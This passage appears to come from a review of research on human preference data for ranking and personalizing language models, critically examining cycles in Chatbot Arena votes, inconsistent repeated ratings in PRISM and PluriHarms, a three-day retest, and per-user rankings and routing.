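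Xing then examined 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. If Bradley–Terry scores fit, the log-odds of each model beating the next add up to zero around every cycle. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total squared size. In 2,000 datasets simulated from a single set of scores, sampling noise alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and the share reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

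This is evidence against a single score per model shared by all users, but not against a mixture of rankings. In the earlier population where 60% of users rank six models alphabetically and 40% in reverse, every user is consistent, yet the cyclic share is 22%. The example of a, b and c also fits a mixture, because the chances that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a add up to 1.88, below the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Limited attention could push the sum above 2 if voters easily told a from b and b from c but had trouble comparing a with c. Xing's test doesn't check whether the sum exceeds 2, so it can't distinguish limited attention from differences between consistent users.

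Xing acknowledges that pooling different voters and prompts can create cycles by itself. The excess of cycles over noise was largest for coding prompts (8.1% against 4.5%), which might be because code is hard to judge, but this could be chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, which the attention account does not easily explain, since mathematical answers can also be hard to check. Ties made up 31% of the votes, and when Xing counted each as half a win for both sides, the evidence for cycles weakened (p = 0.06).

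The misfit is also small. After allowing for noise, the best single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. A single set of scores does not describe these votes correctly, but it predicts the pooled percentages almost as well as possible.

More votes of the same kind would not show whether attention is the cause, because for any values of a, b and c, one can choose a default for each pair that reproduces the percentages exactly. Explanations based on types that depend on the question have the same weakness. Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But those questions had right answers, and response times may work differently for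 preferences.

### Conflicting scores for the same content

Testing whether individuals are consistent requires several answers from the same person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for conflicts in two datasets of ratings, both with scores up to 100. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are. They counted a conflict whenever someone gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

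These figures probably overstate inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts in PRISM involved identical replies. In the other 71 the replies differed, and liking one reply more than another is not inconsistent. A wider search of PRISM found conflicts in 54% to 55% of pairs however similar the prompts were, which suggests that most of these conflicts came from differences between the replies. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that in four of them, one prompt really is more harmful than the other.

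The best evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person twice scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four classes.

| Their classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No genuine preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
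| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

If we take the scores at face value, such cases contradict even a fixed ranking for each user type, because the same person gave different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. But they don't show how common the problem is, since Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. A single person can also count more than once. For example, the three scores for the greeting make three conflicting pairs.

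The researchers assigned the classes by their own judgement, using criteria such as whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first class. Their finding that the type of content predicts the class is therefore partly a result of their own sorting. They accept that a very unstable preference and no preference at all could produce the same scores.

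Like the repeated film ratings, these are scores rather than comparisons, so a conflict does not necessarily mean that the person's ranking has changed.

### Wording and majority labels

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words.

| Subject of both prompts | Average scores | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
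|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One person gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. The average for this pair moved by 15 points, so the wording shifted scores in a common direction, and adding more people would not remove the effect. For the app, individual scores moved in both directions and the averages stayed almost the same. Such shifts could be acceptable when only averages are needed, but not when the goal is to learn each person's ranking.

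Some of these differences may not be mistakes. One of the app prompts asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps, and someone could reasonably consider the second more harmful. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent people changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently here, by grouping the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. The less consistent half of the participants scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average.

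People can look inconsistent on this measure without contradicting themselves. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones within a theme will look less consistent than someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90. The changed verdicts come from simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everybody, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% probably adds the two counts together, and removing the less consistent half alone changes about 11% of the verdicts. The verdicts therefore depend on whose scores are counted, but this doesn't establish that the excluded scores were meaningless.

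Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological traits, and none clearly predicted who would be inconsistent by this measure. In their model, lasting differences between people accounted for only about a tenth of the variation that these traits didn't explain, while differences between themes accounted for about half. A platform therefore couldn't solve the problem by screening out a particular kind of person.

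### The same comparison three days later

A small retest comes closer to the repeated comparisons needed to test the consistency assumption. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one reply used stored information about the person and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons with the same texts, without seeing their earlier answers.

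| First answer | Comparisons | Same reply preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| One reply much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| One reply slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Both groups | 75 | 68.0% |

The prompt, the replies and the person were the same both times, so a type defined by these three can't explain the changes. To explain them, the type would also have to include something that changed within three days, such as the person's mood or which aspect of the replies they noticed.

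If people had fixed preferences and reported them with random errors, 68% agreement would imply that one answer in five was wrong, twice the error rate in the earlier sorting examples. Inserting a new option into a ranking of 15 takes four answers, and a user would then get all four right only 41% of the time, instead of 66%.

These numbers are rough because they come from only ten people. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals. However, the researchers chose pairs of replies that differed substantially, which should have made it easier to answer the same way twice.

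### Personal rankings of frequent voters

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for individual users. In an early Chatbot Arena dataset, 115 of the 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times. For each of these 115, they computed one ranking with Bradley–Terry scores and another with Elo ratings, which are updated after every vote. The average correlation between the personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 for Elo and 0.04 for Bradley–Terry, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

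They conclude that most people's preferences differ greatly from the overall ranking. If true, that would be evidence against a single score for everyone and for lasting differences between users. But both methods used the same votes, so differences in people's tastes can't explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.04. The gap suggests that at least one method is unreliable with so little data.

The users wrote 59 different prompts on average, and there were 20 models. With one vote per prompt, a typical user saw each model about six times. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons will lose most of six comparisons 18% of the time and win exactly half of them 28% of the time, so personal rankings would differ from the overall one even if all users had the same tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with the correlation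 that would result if all users shared one set of scores. Simulated votes could provide that benchmark, as Xing used them to measure noise. One could also rank the models separately using each half of a user's votes and check whether the two rankings agree.

Even a reliable personal ranking might reflect what a person asks about rather than their tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues found that these users wrote about very different topics. A programmer and a novelist could have different rankings even if each would agree with the other's votes.

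### Does the person or the prompt matter more?

Fradkin and colleagues try to separate the two. In their statistical model, the value of a reply depends on its accuracy, 13 features such as length and emoji, the model that wrote it, and the prompt. The weights on many of these factors vary between users. A language model judged the accuracy of the replies, so some apparent differences in taste may reflect the judging model's mistakes.

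The average user is estimated to slightly prefer a reply with a table to the same reply without one, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the reply without the table. About 16% give no weight to a reply's judged accuracy. A model with three distinct groups of users fits the data slightly better: 35% give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average.

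To estimate how much this variation matters, Fradkin and colleagues collected replies from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users. They tested rules for choosing among the replies against a baseline of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. A rule based only on the prompt chooses a reply that the simulated user prefers to Gemini's 54% of the time. The figure is 55% for a rule based only on the user's tastes and 65% for a rule based on both. These percentages are predictions from the fitted model, and no real users voted on the chosen replies.

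The 54% and 55% aren't directly comparable. The prompt rule uses the text of all ten replies to choose one, while the user rule assigns each user one model for all prompts without using the text of any reply. The next table separates these differences on a smaller set of prompts.

| What the rule knows | Win rate if it chooses a model in advance | Win rate if it reads all ten replies first |
|---|---|---|
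| The prompt | 50% | 53% |
| The user's tastes | 55% | – |
| Both | 56% | 65% |

When a rule chooses a model before the replies are seen, information about the user helps more than information about the prompt. This is partly because Fradkin and colleagues' forecasts from prompts were poor. On a smaller set of prompts, choosing by each model's average performance on the prompt would gain about half as much as choosing based on the replies, while choosing by the forecasts gained only 5% as much.

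Much of the 65% win rate also comes from choosing among replies, whichever model wrote them. If Gemini 2.5 Pro writes all ten replies and the rule is given the user's tastes, the rule still wins 61% of the time. A fixed ranking of models, even a separate one for each user, would miss most of this gain.

### Where the user tastes come from

Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as if it came from a different person. They use the pattern of votes across the population, including votes for "both bad", to infer how much tastes vary. Suppose that all replies are equally good apart from emoji, and just good enough that a user is equally likely to choose the first, choose the second or reject both. If nobody cares about emoji, a third of votes are "both bad". If instead half of users like emoji and half dislike them equally strongly, with weights of 2 and −2, the share of "both bad" votes rises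 to 43% when both replies contain emoji.

If everybody disliked emoji, the share of votes rejecting both replies could rise by the same amount, but a reply with emoji would lose to one without. If tastes are split, the reply with emoji wins 60% of the votes that name a winner, because people who dislike emoji often reject both replies instead of choosing one. Together, these percentages show how much tastes vary without linking any two votes to the same person.

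These percentages don't show whether users' tastes last. They would be the same if every user drew a new attitude to emoji before each vote. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that all their predictions assume that a user's tastes stay the same across prompts. If tastes changed completely from vote to vote, knowing a user's past tastes wouldn't help predict the next vote, and the 65% would fall to the 54% that the prompt rule achieves. The results therefore show how useful persistent types would be for prediction if they exist.

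In another simulation, a system learned users' tastes from their votes, and 40 comparisons per user were enough to reach a win rate of 60%. The simulation also assumed that users' tastes last, and the average Arena user had made fewer than four comparisons by January 2024.

### Answers that express no preference

One response to this evidence is to use a richer model of noise, with separate error rates for different people or questions. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) take a related approach in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*. Their method gives each model a separate score for each prompt and assumes that all users share these scores. If preferences on a prompt form cycles, the method looks for the closest set of Bradley–Terry scores and corrects its estimates for the misfit.

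Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer models could fit the inconsistencies they found. They also accept that if somebody chooses *a* over *b* in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for *a*. But they object that some answers express no preference at all. Survey researchers call these non-attitudes, a term from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. A hidden type is supposed to be a ranking that explains the answer, but in these cases there may be no such ranking.

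The 68% agreement in the three-day retest is consistent with a population in which everyone has a fixed preference but gives the wrong answer one time in five. It is equally consistent with a population in which people have no preference in 64% of comparisons and answer those at random, but never make a mistake in the rest. More repetitions would help distinguish the two. If people answered each question four times, independently, their answers would split two against two in 15% of comparisons in the first population and 24% in the second.

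The distinction affects what a method should do. Suppose 30% of users have no preference between some outside model and their favourite member of a committee of five, and choose at random. If 10% of the other users prefer the outside model, its recorded support is 22%, of which 15 points come from random choices and 7 from users who prefer it. This exceeds local stability's limit of 20%. Asking each user three times and taking the majority would correct most random errors, but it would leave the 22% unchanged, because an indifferent user's majority answer is still equally likely to favour either model. The method would report a neglected minority, but about two thirds of its members would have chosen at random.

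A noise model can represent such users if it allows some people to have no preference on some questions. So the objection is mainly to fitting richer models to data that can't distinguish the cases. Letting people say they have no preference would also help. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, 17% of Arena votes were ties, and a method that requires a winner would have to discard these votes or force a choice.

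Repeating a question can't show whether people interpret it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can answer with perfect consistency, so each has a persistent type, but they are answering different questions. A method that treats this as a difference in values would misinterpret both people's answers.

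Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing people 5% to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between, to detect the inconsistencies that repetition can reveal. They estimate that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, so at those rates each person would have to answer about 200 questions or more.
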